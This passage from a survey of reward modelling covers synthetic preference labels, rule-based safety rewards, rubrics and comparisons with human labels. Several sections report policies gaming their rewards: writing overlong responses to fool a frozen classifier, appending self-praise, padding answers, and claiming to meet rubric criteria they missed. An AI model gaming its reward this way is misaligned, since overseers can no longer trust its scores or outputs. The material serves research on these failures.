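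After five rounds, the RewardBench score had risen from 75.4 to 88.3. Repeatedly training the same starting model on human labels from HelpSteer2 raised the score to 87.0. On MT-Bench, however, agreement with people rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. The method clearly taught the judge to catch the kinds of faults in RewardBench, but the evidence that it improved judgement of ordinary conversations is weak.

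### Ranking responses by who wrote them

A developer can also keep the request the same and change the model that answers it. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) assumed that a larger model given more and better worked examples usually writes a better answer. Their system, ALMoST, produced five responses to each of 10,000 model-written prompts, and the researchers ranked the responses by the size of the model and the number and quality of its examples.

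They later tested the assumption by having GPT-4 compare each set-up with Alpaca-7B, a model trained on InstructGPT's outputs. GPT-4 saw answers to 80 questions in both orders, for 160 verdicts per set-up:

| Assumed rank | Model | Worked examples in the prompt | Wins out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLaMA-30B | Three, written by the researchers | 77 |
| 2 | LLaMA-30B | Five, from a standard set | 39 |
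| 3 | LLaMA-13B | Three, from the standard set | 17 |
| 4 | LLaMA-7B | Three, from the standard set | 12 |
| 5 | LLaMA-7B | One, from the standard set | 12 |

The order is mostly right, but the gaps between neighbouring set-ups are very uneven. These results don't distinguish the last two set-ups, so a label that ranks one above the other is little better than a guess. The examples in the prompt mattered more than the size of the model. LLaMA-7B with the researchers' own examples won 52 times, more than LLaMA-30B with the standard ones. Kim and colleagues had written their examples to be more faithful to the request, but also longer and more carefully formatted. The top-ranked responses therefore probably differed from the rest in length and layout as well as in quality.

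Kim and colleagues filtered the pairs with simple rules. They removed pairs whose preferred response contained phrases such as "I don't know". They also kept a pair only if the preferred response was longer than the other one, or longer than the average for that prompt minus half a standard deviation. If the average is 400 characters and the standard deviation is 200, the cutoff is 300, so a preferred response of 350 characters passes even against one of 500, but one of 200 passes only against a shorter response. They wanted to remove very short, failed responses without making the longer response win every time.

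The other filter was a reward model trained on 20,000 pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Kim and colleagues kept only the pairs where this model agreed with the assumed ranking. Five ranked responses to each of 10,000 prompts could form up to 100,000 pairs, and the final dataset had about 13,000.

They tested the resulting reward model on conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful response:

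| Training data or rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer response | 59.4% |
| ALMoST pairs with both filters | 65.2% |
| ALMoST pairs without the StackExchange filter | 63.3% |
| ALMoST pairs without the rules | 55.5% |
| StackExchange pairs alone | 63.7% |
| About 44,000 human-labelled pairs | 71.8% |

Without the rules, the reward model did worse than picking the longer response. Assuming that stronger set-ups write better answers was not enough to produce useful labels, even with the StackExchange filter. The full method beat the StackExchange pairs by only 1.5 points, so StackExchange alone may provide much of the same accuracy.

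The reward model was still good enough to improve a policy. Kim and colleagues used it to select the best of four responses for supervised fine-tuning and then as the reward in reinforcement learning. People preferred the final 7B model to Alpaca in 55% of comparisons. It won a quarter of its comparisons with Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's conversations, and tied another quarter.

### Rewarding text for its source

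A developer can drop the filters and train a classifier only to tell one model's text from another's. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call this generative adversarial distillation. They collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to about 200,000 prompts, paired them with responses from a much smaller policy, and treated GPT-5-Chat's response as the better one in every pair. They trained the classifier on these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss and used its score as the policy's reward.

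Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved what such a classifier computes if it has unlimited data and can represent any function. Write τ(y | x) for the probability that the stronger model gives response y to prompt x, and π(y | x) for the policy's probability. Suppose someone shows the classifier one response from each model without saying which is which. The odds that y₁ came from the stronger model are τ(y₁ | x) π(y₂ | x) to τ(y₂ | x) π(y₁ | x). The logarithm of these odds splits into one term for each response, which is exactly the form that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The ideal score is therefore

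r(x, y) = log [τ(y | x) / π(y | x)] + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every response to the prompt. This score measures how typical a response is of the stronger model compared with the policy. Quality affects it only where the two models differ in quality.

Suppose the stronger model answers correctly 90% of the time and the policy 80%. The ideal score is higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one by log (0.9/0.8) − log (0.1/0.2), or 0.81. Suppose also that, whether or not the answer is correct, the stronger model ends 80% of its answers with an offer of further help and the policy ends 20% that way. The offer adds log (0.8/0.2) − log (0.2/0.8), or 2.77, to the score. A wrong answer with the offer would therefore score well above a correct answer without it, even though every label in the training data correctly identifies which model wrote each response.

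The same algebra applies to RLCD if τ stands for the model under the good prompt and π for the model under the bad one. This is why Yang and colleagues tried to make the two prompts look alike. Their policies may still have learned a side effect of how the pairs were made. On helpfulness prompts with 7B data, the policy trained on contrasted pairs wrote an average of 118 tokens (short pieces of text, often words), compared with 35 for the policy trained on AI labels. Some of the extra length was surely useful, since a fuller answer often helps, but these results don't show how much was useful and how much came from the way the pairs were made.

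In theory, rewarding text for coming from the stronger model should still teach the policy everything that model does well. If π is the policy's starting point and the KL penalty has a coefficient of 1, the policy that maximises the objective reproduces the stronger model exactly, including both its correct answers and its habits. But a real classifier is imperfect, and may detect surface habits much more easily than errors of reasoning.

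When Ye and colleagues trained a classifier on the policy's early responses and then froze it, the policy began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like GPT-5-Chat's. Retraining the classifier throughout on the policy's latest responses kept training stable. This method raised a 7B Qwen2.5 model's chat score, as rated by GPT-4o, from 48.7 to 50.8. The model scored 49.2 after plain supervised training on the same GPT-5-Chat responses, and GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7.

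The method did much less for mathematics. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model with a newer GPT model as the teacher and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. With the source classifier as the reward, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 27.5%. It reached 62.5% when the teacher graded the responses directly, and 65.0% with the researchers' own method, which checks responses against a list of criteria. Hong and colleagues had an interest in their own method's success, but plain grading by the teacher also raised accuracy far more than the source classifier did. A separate test with an open teacher model also suggests that the more typical text is not always the correct one. In comparisons of a correct solution with a wrong one, the teacher assigned a higher probability to the correct one only 35% of the time.

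Other researchers use source labels only as preparation. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained a reward model called POLAR on text from many language models, none of which counted as the best. Each training example had a prompt, two responses from model A and one from model B. With the first of A's responses as a reference, the reward model learned to score A's other response above B's:

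loss = −log σ(r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B₁)).

This stage teaches the reward model to detect similarity to a reference without favouring any particular style. People then ranked three responses to the same prompt. The top one became the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second above the third. During reinforcement learning, POLAR needs a reference answer for every prompt and rewards the policy for responses that resemble it in the ways people cared about.

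Dou and colleagues measured what each of these parts contributed by training one policy, InternLM3-8B, against different versions of the 7B reward model. The policy averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks before reinforcement learning. An ordinary reward model, trained on the same human rankings without references, raised this to 59.7. Adding references gave 60.8, and adding the stage with source labels gave 63.2, so that stage accounted for 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained. It hardly changed how well the reward model predicted human preferences on a fixed test set, so its benefit appeared mainly when a policy was trained against the reward model.

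### The best and worst of many samples

A developer who already has a reward model can use it to find pairs with a clear difference. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the initial policy. They used a preference model trained on human labels to pick the best and worst responses through a knockout tournament, and paired the two. They then trained a new reward model on an equal mixture of these pairs and the original human ones. The preference model still compares responses, but nobody needs to label the new pairs, and the responses are on-policy, at least at the start of reinforcement learning.

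Choosing extremes makes a large difference. Pace and colleagues tested several ways of using the old model on summaries of Reddit posts. They measured the new reward model's accuracy on human preferences. They also had it choose the best of 64 new responses and asked a separately trained judge whether this choice was better than an ordinary response:

| Training data | Accuracy | Chosen response preferred |
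|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus ordinary pairs labelled by the old model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus the best response paired with a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus the best paired with the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Ordinary pairs labelled by the old model made the new model slightly worse, because many were close in quality and the old model often mislabelled those. The best-and-worst pairs helped about as much as, or more than, adding the other half of the human labels. Discarding the pairs the old model was least confident about helped further.

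Pace and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the probability that a label is correct. They assume that the old model's estimate of the probability that one response is better is never off by more than ε, and that the policy can produce some pair in which one response is certainly better. The old model must then give that pair a probability of at least 1 − ε. With enough samples, the pair it ranks as clearest gets at least as much, so the true probability that its label is correct is at least 1 − 2ε. This bound is 80% if ε is 0.1, but only 50%, the same as random labeling, if ε is 0.25.

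A new reward model can learn the old model's mistakes even from correct labels. Suppose the old model's score for a response is the response's true quality plus an error, and both vary equally across responses. The highest-scoring of 64 responses probably has both high quality and a large error in its favour, and the lowest-scoring probably has the reverse. On average, half the gap between their scores comes from quality and half from error. The gap is so wide that more than 99% of such pairs are labelled correctly, but the preferred response exceeds the other by as much in whatever the old model overvalues as in quality.

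Random errors average out over many prompts, as other label noise does. But if the old model consistently overrates confident language, the preferred responses will nearly always be the more confident ones, and the new reward model will learn to reward confidence. A person checking the labels would miss the problem because they would agree with almost all of them.

Pace and colleagues recognised a related danger, that a large enough sample would include responses that exploit the old model's flaws, but they saw no sign of it with up to 64 samples. Gains were smaller when the old model was less accurate, as the guarantee would suggest. When they repeated the process with samples from the newly trained policy, the reward model became less accurate on the existing human comparisons but better at choosing among the policy's own responses, which is its task in reinforcement learning.

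Published comparisons disagree about which method is best. Pace and colleagues found larger gains from best-and-worst pairs than from RLCD. Shen and colleagues found the reverse, though their differences between synthetic methods were small. On Reddit summaries, one of their small reward models reached 70.3% with best-and-worst pairs, 70.7% with RLCD, 71.5% with RMBoost and 74.6% with human labels. Each team's own method came first in its own tests. The results may also differ because Pace and colleagues selected their pairs with a model trained on human preferences for the same task and mixed human labels into the training data.

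## How are written rules turned into a trained reward?

The contrasting prompts in the previous section named one broad quality, such as harmlessness. A company's safety guidelines are far more detailed. They may require refusals to contain a short apology and no lecture, and replies to be gentler when someone mentions suicide. Constitutional AI's principles leave such details to the labelling model, and human labellers don't always get them right either. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes labellers who favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help people in other countries. Correcting such a habit often requires collecting new labels.

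Mu and colleagues instead turned the guidelines into a list of small rules and used model-written responses to learn how much each rule should count. OpenAI has used such rewards since it launched GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

### From guidelines to yes-or-no questions

The guidelines in the experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigned each request one of three kinds of reply. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used when people mention harming themselves, also acknowledges their feelings. The third kind, compliance, is for harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to steal a base in baseball.

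Mu and colleagues broke the guidelines into 21 true-or-false propositions about a response, for example that it contains an apology, criticises the user's morals, or contains disallowed content. They had noticed that language models answer narrow questions like these more accurately than they rate a response against a whole set of guidelines. Rules then rank responses by which propositions are true of them. When a hard refusal is called for, a brief apology and refusal with no undesirable traits ranks highest, a judgemental refusal ranks lower, and a response with disallowed content ranks last.

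A judge model evaluated whether each proposition was true. Its prompt contained the relevant guidelines and some worked examples, and the researchers converted its probabilities for "yes" and "no" into a probability that the proposition was true. They chose a judge trained only to be helpful because it identified disallowed content more precisely.

The researchers labelled 518 synthetic responses by hand to tune the judge's prompts. They used no other human safety labels to build the reward, but the ordinary reward model it supplements was trained on human comparisons of helpfulness.

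### Learning the weights

That ordinary reward model may prefer a dangerous answer because it is informative. The rules have to outweigh this preference without drowning out everything else the reward model has learned. Mu and colleagues therefore add a weighted sum to its score r(x, y):

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x, y).

Each φ is a feature of the response and each w is its weight. Most features are the probabilities of single propositions. Five others are the probabilities that the response belongs to a broader class, such as "ideal" or "disallowed". The researchers compute these by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions. There are 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

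The weights are fitted to responses whose labels are known because a model wrote each response to have specified traits. The model wrote four responses for each of about 6,700 prompts. If the prompt called for a refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one response containing the disallowed content. Automatic filters checked that each response had the intended traits, and the model tried again if it did not. The filters included the judge's own verdicts on the propositions, so they could miss an error that the judge made consistently.

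The researchers then fitted the weights with a hinge loss. For two responses of which y₁ should rank higher, it is

loss = max(0, 1 + R(x, y₂) − R(x, y₁)).

The loss reaches zero once the better response scores 1 point higher than the worse one, so training doesn't widen the gap further. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each kind of reply were enough. The ideal responses also served as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

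### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's car, and a model writes three responses. One apologises and declines. Another declines and calls the user a thief. The last explains how to do it. With invented but plausible numbers, the judge's probabilities and the scores might be:

| Response | Declines | Judges the user | Disallowed content | Helpfulness score | Score from rules | Total |
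|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Flawed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unacceptable | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The helpfulness scores alone put the responses in exactly the wrong order. The rule weights are 2 for declining, −1.5 for judging the user and −2.5 for disallowed content. For the flawed refusal, the rules contribute 2 × 0.9 − 1.5 × 0.9 − 2.5 × 0.1, or 0.2. Adding the rules' contributions to the helpfulness scores puts the responses in the right order. Each response then scores at least 1 higher than the next, so the hinge loss is zero for every pair.

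These weights suit only this reward model. If another model's helpfulness scores were all twice as high, the flawed refusal and the break-in instructions would tie at 1.0, and the developer would have to fit the weights again.

### Results against human labels

For the comparison with human feedback, labellers who had worked with similar guidelines for months rated four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. Mu and colleagues added these ratings to the reward model's training data. Members of the research team then evaluated the resulting policies without knowing which was which. The last column gives results on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, as graded by Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2:

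| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Safe on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

Mu and colleagues combine the first two columns into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. Rule-based rewards scored 97.1 and human labels 91.7, but the policy with no safety training scored 95.8, so this measure favours policies that seldom refuse. Human labels produced the safer policy, with a failure rate of 1.2% on WildChat against 4.8% for the policy trained with rules. A company that considers one dangerous answer worse than several needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human labels.

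The human baseline also had a gap in its training data. Its first version refused every safe request in the evaluation, because only a third of the safe prompts in the data came with a refusal ranked as bad, so the reward model had few examples of needless refusals ranked as bad. The researchers added more bad refusals from a list of about 50 and retrained the policy, which gave the results in the table. The comparison therefore tests each dataset's coverage as well as the quality of its labels. Coverage is easier to control when responses are written to order, since the developer decides which faults each set will contain.

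In experiments with smaller policies, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels reduced needless refusals by 16 percentage points.

### Rules that can change without retraining

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an earlier, simpler version of this method, in which GPT-4 itself judged the policy's outputs with no worked examples or special training for the task. It received each output with a multiple-choice rubric written by people. Using one such rubric, it classified the output as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a bad style, disallowed content or a safe answer. The policy earned a reward for refusing prompts that asked for harmful content and for answering safe prompts. GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI did not measure how much of this improvement came from the judge.

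With either of OpenAI's methods, a developer can change a rule by editing the judge's prompt. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives a trained reward model the same flexibility by including the principles in its input. The score becomes r(x, y, p), where p is a list of principles in plain English.

The reward model must learn from its training data that the better response depends on the principles. Sun and colleagues sampled two responses to each of about 9,800 prompts and had the same model compare them under each principle separately, with the responses shown in both orders. They then built training examples by drawing a few principles at random and replacing some with their opposites. They labelled each example according to the principle that most strongly favoured one response. Suppose conciseness favours response A by 0.5 and honesty favours response B by 2.0. The label is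 then B, but it becomes A if the example contains the opposite of the honesty principle, so a reward model that ignored the principles could not predict both labels.

This flexibility helped when policies began to exploit the reward, for example by ending their answers with self-praise. In one test, Sun and colleagues added such praise to responses to mislead the reward model. With its usual helpfulness principles, the reward model picked the better response only 17.3% of the time. Adding principles such as one against commenting on one's own response raised this to 89.8% without retraining. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell slightly, from 72.1% to 69.8%. Someone must still notice and describe the exploit before this fix can be applied.

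Sun and colleagues list zero human preference annotations for their system, but they first trained the reward model on 160,000 human comparisons that Anthropic had published, along with other data.

Later work has tried to make such models apply principles that were not in their training data, and *RewardAnything* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this ability. A reward model can also generate its own principles. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that these barely improved the model's judgements, whereas a filtered selection helped significantly. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, one model scored 64.0 with its own principles and 68.0 with the filtered ones.

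### Rubrics written for each prompt

A general rule such as "be accurate" is little help to a judge on a question such as the right dose of a drug. Since 2025, many developers have therefore used rubrics, lists of criteria written for a single prompt. Lambert describes reinforcement learning with rubrics as an established way to improve skills such as scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

Language models usually write the rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a medical or scientific question with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. For a question about treating a patient whose blood was too acidic, one essential criterion required the answer to recommend about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate in the first four hours.

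During reinforcement learning, a judge checks the policy's response against the criteria. In the explicit version of the method, the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A response that meets an essential and an optional criterion but misses an important one scores 1.3 / 2.0, or 0.65. In the implicit version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

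Gunjal and colleagues used OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini as the judge, without training it. The synthetic data in their method are therefore mainly the rubrics, whereas Sun and colleagues trained their reward model on synthetic judgements.

To compare sources of rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7B policy with different rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The rubric rewards here are the implicit version:

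| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

On HealthBench, a reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Model-written rubrics did about as well as human ones, as long as the model had a good answer to work from. The test favoured rubric training in general, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics and GPT-4o-mini judged answers in both training and testing. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that needs no rubric, rubric training beat plain ratings by up to 7% in relative terms.

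Rubrics can also supplement rewards for correct final answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes experiments in which combining the two worked better than using either alone, and others in which rubrics penalised faulty reasoning that had led to a correct answer. *AdaPRA* (2026) applies rubrics to data-science agents, using a judge that can revise its criteria as it follows a long series of actions.

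### How transparent is the reward?

Gunjal and colleagues call rubrics a transparent alternative to opaque reward models. This is partly true, because anyone can read a rule and argue with it, and a developer can see which criterion lowered a score. The cause of a bad score is harder to find in an ordinary reward model with billions of parameters. But the policy's reward depends on how the judge applies each rule, which may not be how its author intended.

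Mu and colleagues tested judges of four sizes on responses they had labelled by hand. Average accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest judge to 94% for the largest. The largest judge's accuracy still varied by proposition, from 99.6% on threatening language to 82.9% on whether a response fully answered the request. Policies trained with smaller judges refused more safe requests, although the written rules were the same. In the car example, if the judge missed the insult and gave "judges the user" a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.9, the flawed refusal would score 1.65, higher than the ideal one.

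Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how judges misapply rubrics. They trained policies with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model as the judge, and checked the judge's verdicts against those of three leading models. Many of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes involved criteria with two requirements, where it gave credit to responses that met only one. It also accepted responses that were merely on topic, or inferred claims that the responses never made. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

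Rule weights are hard to interpret, even when they are published. Mu and colleagues set them by hand, from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for one with disallowed content. Only 3% of the resulting policy's hard refusals had the ideal style. Multiplying every weight by ten raised this to 68%, and fitted weights gave 77%. Someone reading the rules could not have predicted these differences, because the rules and their order of importance had not changed.

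Fitted weights also depend on which synthetic responses the developer included. In the car example, weights of 4 for declining and −0.5 for disallowed content produce the same gaps between the three responses as the original 2 and −2.5. But the policy might learn to apologise, decline and then explain the break-in anyway. If this response has a helpfulness score of 1.6, the original weights give it a total of 1.0, below the ideal refusal's 1.6. The alternative weights give it 4.6, above the ideal refusal's 3.6. The developer can't tell from the three examples which weights are safe, because none of them both declines and contains disallowed content. Mu and colleagues use combined features and penalise large weights, which makes this failure less likely, but their weights were also learned from the faults that someone thought to include.

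Readability can also conflict with performance. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from the implicit version, in which the judge combines the criteria in a way nobody can inspect. In a separate test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

Finally, a rubric may omit something important. Even with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that models grading with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models grading without it preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the gains were on criteria that reward including something, which a policy can satisfy by adding material. The rubric was easy to read, but to catch this problem, readers would have had to notice what it left out.

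Researchers have begun to address these weaknesses separately. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes how to repair faulty rubrics before training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step so that the policy cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the policy's answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when the required explanation was missing. The researchers regraded such answers with a judge that had to quote the text supporting each point, so a person can check how the judge applied a rule as well as the rule itself.

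## Do these reward models work as well as those trained on human labels?

The comparisons with human labels described so far changed more than the labels. Bai and colleagues gave their two groups of crowdworkers different instructions, and Mu and colleagues' human-labelled data contained few examples of needless refusals ranked as bad. Lee and colleagues came closer to changing only the labels. They had PaLM 2 Large relabel existing sets of human-labelled preference pairs, then trained separate reward models on the human labels and the PaLM labels.

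### Same pairs, different labels

The three tasks were summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. All the reward models and policies started from versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and the reinforcement learning was the same for both kinds of label. Three people rated each example. They ranked the policies' responses without ties, except on harmlessness, where they judged each response separately because many were equally safe. The baseline is the supervised model from which each policy started:

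| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful responses preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Responses rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| The same, corrected for length | 91% | 78% |

The small differences on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness. Its advantage on harmlessness was significant.

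The correction matters because people tend to prefer longer summaries. Summaries from both trained policies averaged just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted people's choices from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate what people would choose if the lengths were equal. This removed more than half of each policy's lead over the baseline but hardly changed the comparison between model-generated and human labels.

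A test that finds no significant difference can still miss a small one. Lee and colleagues also chose when to stop training each policy. They took four high-scoring versions, had a language model compare them with the baseline, and read about a dozen examples themselves, so the results compare two policies at well-chosen stopping points. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after the correction for length.

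The harmlessness result may partly reflect who rated the policies. The raters were not the workers who labelled the original pairs, and their idea of harm may have differed from the one a policy learns from those workers' labels.

### Combined labels and costs

If people and models make different mistakes, a reward model might learn more from both than from either alone. Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries by training a reward model on human and AI labels together. People preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained using human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. Lee and colleagues suggested that a much larger share of AI labels might work better, since these cost so little.

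The estimate of six cents for an AI label assumed two passes through GPT-4, each with 830 tokens of input and 61 of output. The estimate of 67 cents for a human label assumed that a worker read 304 words at Google's 2023 rate for simple classification. It left out the cost of training the workers, and experts would charge more.

Model prices have since fallen. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) paid about a quarter of a cent for two calls to GPT-4o, one to criticise a prompt and one to rewrite it. Labelling a pair twice probably takes a similar amount of work. Larger judging tasks can still be expensive. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-4o's scores for several responses to each of the 271,000 prompts in one open dataset cost about $10,000, or nearly four cents a prompt. At Lambert's more recent prices, human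 labels cost more than 100 times as much as AI labels, up from about 11 times.

### How a less accurate reward model can be as useful

On pairwise accuracy, the human labels won every time:

| Task | Reward model trained on AI labels | Reward model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue | 69.7% | 72.1% |

This test favours human labels, because the held-out labels came from the same source as the human training labels. A reward model can gain accuracy by learning those workers' tastes, which other people may not share. On helpfulness, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the workers at most 69% of the time, so a reward model that copied its choices was unlikely to reach 76%.

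Among the AI-labelled reward models, too, the more accurate ones did not always produce better policies. Labels from the bare prompt produced a reward model with 77.9% accuracy, and labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning produced one with 74.2%. Yet people preferred summaries from the policy trained with the second reward model, by 55% to 45% after the correction for length. Labels from the smallest PaLM 2 model produced a reward model with only 66.4% accuracy, but the policy trained with it had a length-corrected win rate of 59% over the baseline, the same as with the largest labeller.

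Pairwise accuracy takes no account of how far apart the scores are, which also matters in reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the spread of scores across the policy's responses to a prompt, which they call reward variance:

Var = ½ × average of [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]²,

where y and y′ are two responses sampled from the policy. If the policy's responses all score nearly the same, training has little to tell it which ones to write more often.

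Suppose a policy is equally likely to give answers A, B and C, where A is the best and C the worst. On a scale from −1 to 1, one reward model scores them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, so it orders all three pairs correctly. Another scores them 1.0, −0.6 and −0.4, so it wrongly ranks C above B. In a simple policy, the push towards an answer is proportional to its score minus the average score. For A, that is 0.02 with the first reward model and 1.0 with the second, so the less accurate model pushes the policy towards the best answer 50 times as hard. Multiplying all of the first model's scores by 50 would correct the weak push on this prompt, but it would also exaggerate gaps that are already wide on other prompts.

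Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also proved, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, that the policy can improve arbitrarily slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model but quickly with a very inaccurate one.

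Their experiments used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement, so that they could measure "true" quality exactly. They trained five reward models with different shares of on-policy data and used them to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They also tested ArmoRM's own scores, and a version of those scores with the same order but smaller gaps. All the scores were on a common scale:

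| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on on-policy pairs | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half on-policy pairs | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on no on-policy pairs | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True quality | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True quality with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with small gaps between its scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the reward models worked better than rewarding true quality directly. After one pass, the policy's improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the perfect reward, which was deliberately weakened, so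 it does not mean that accuracy is harmful. A measure combining variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

The reward model's accuracy matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall. This fits the results of Lee and colleagues, who chose carefully when to stop training. They did not report the variance of their reward models, so variance is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the policies' equal performance in their experiment.

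### Do benchmark scores predict the policy?

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score, so it matters how well these scores predict results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. In most of the test, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four.

They first used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The models' scores on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. This task resembles the benchmark because both only require the reward model to choose among finished responses.

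In reinforcement learning, the link between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the resulting policy was much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced almost equally good ones. These policies averaged about 60 on nine tests, up from 54.1 before training. Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped, and these had either started from a different model than the policy or been trained on a different set of prompts.

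Lee and colleagues avoided both problems because their reward models came from the same small PaLM 2 model as the policy, and both versions used the same pairs. If accuracy has a similar plateau in their setup, a gap of five or eight points may fall within it. For a developer who buys or downloads synthetic preference data, how well the data matches the policy may matter more than a few points of label accuracy.

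Other studies also found a loose connection between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained better question-answering policies with moderately accurate reward models than with highly accurate ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), how easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more than the reward model's RewardBench score. A reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to push the policy towards longer answers, whereas one with 72 billion kept lengths much steadier.

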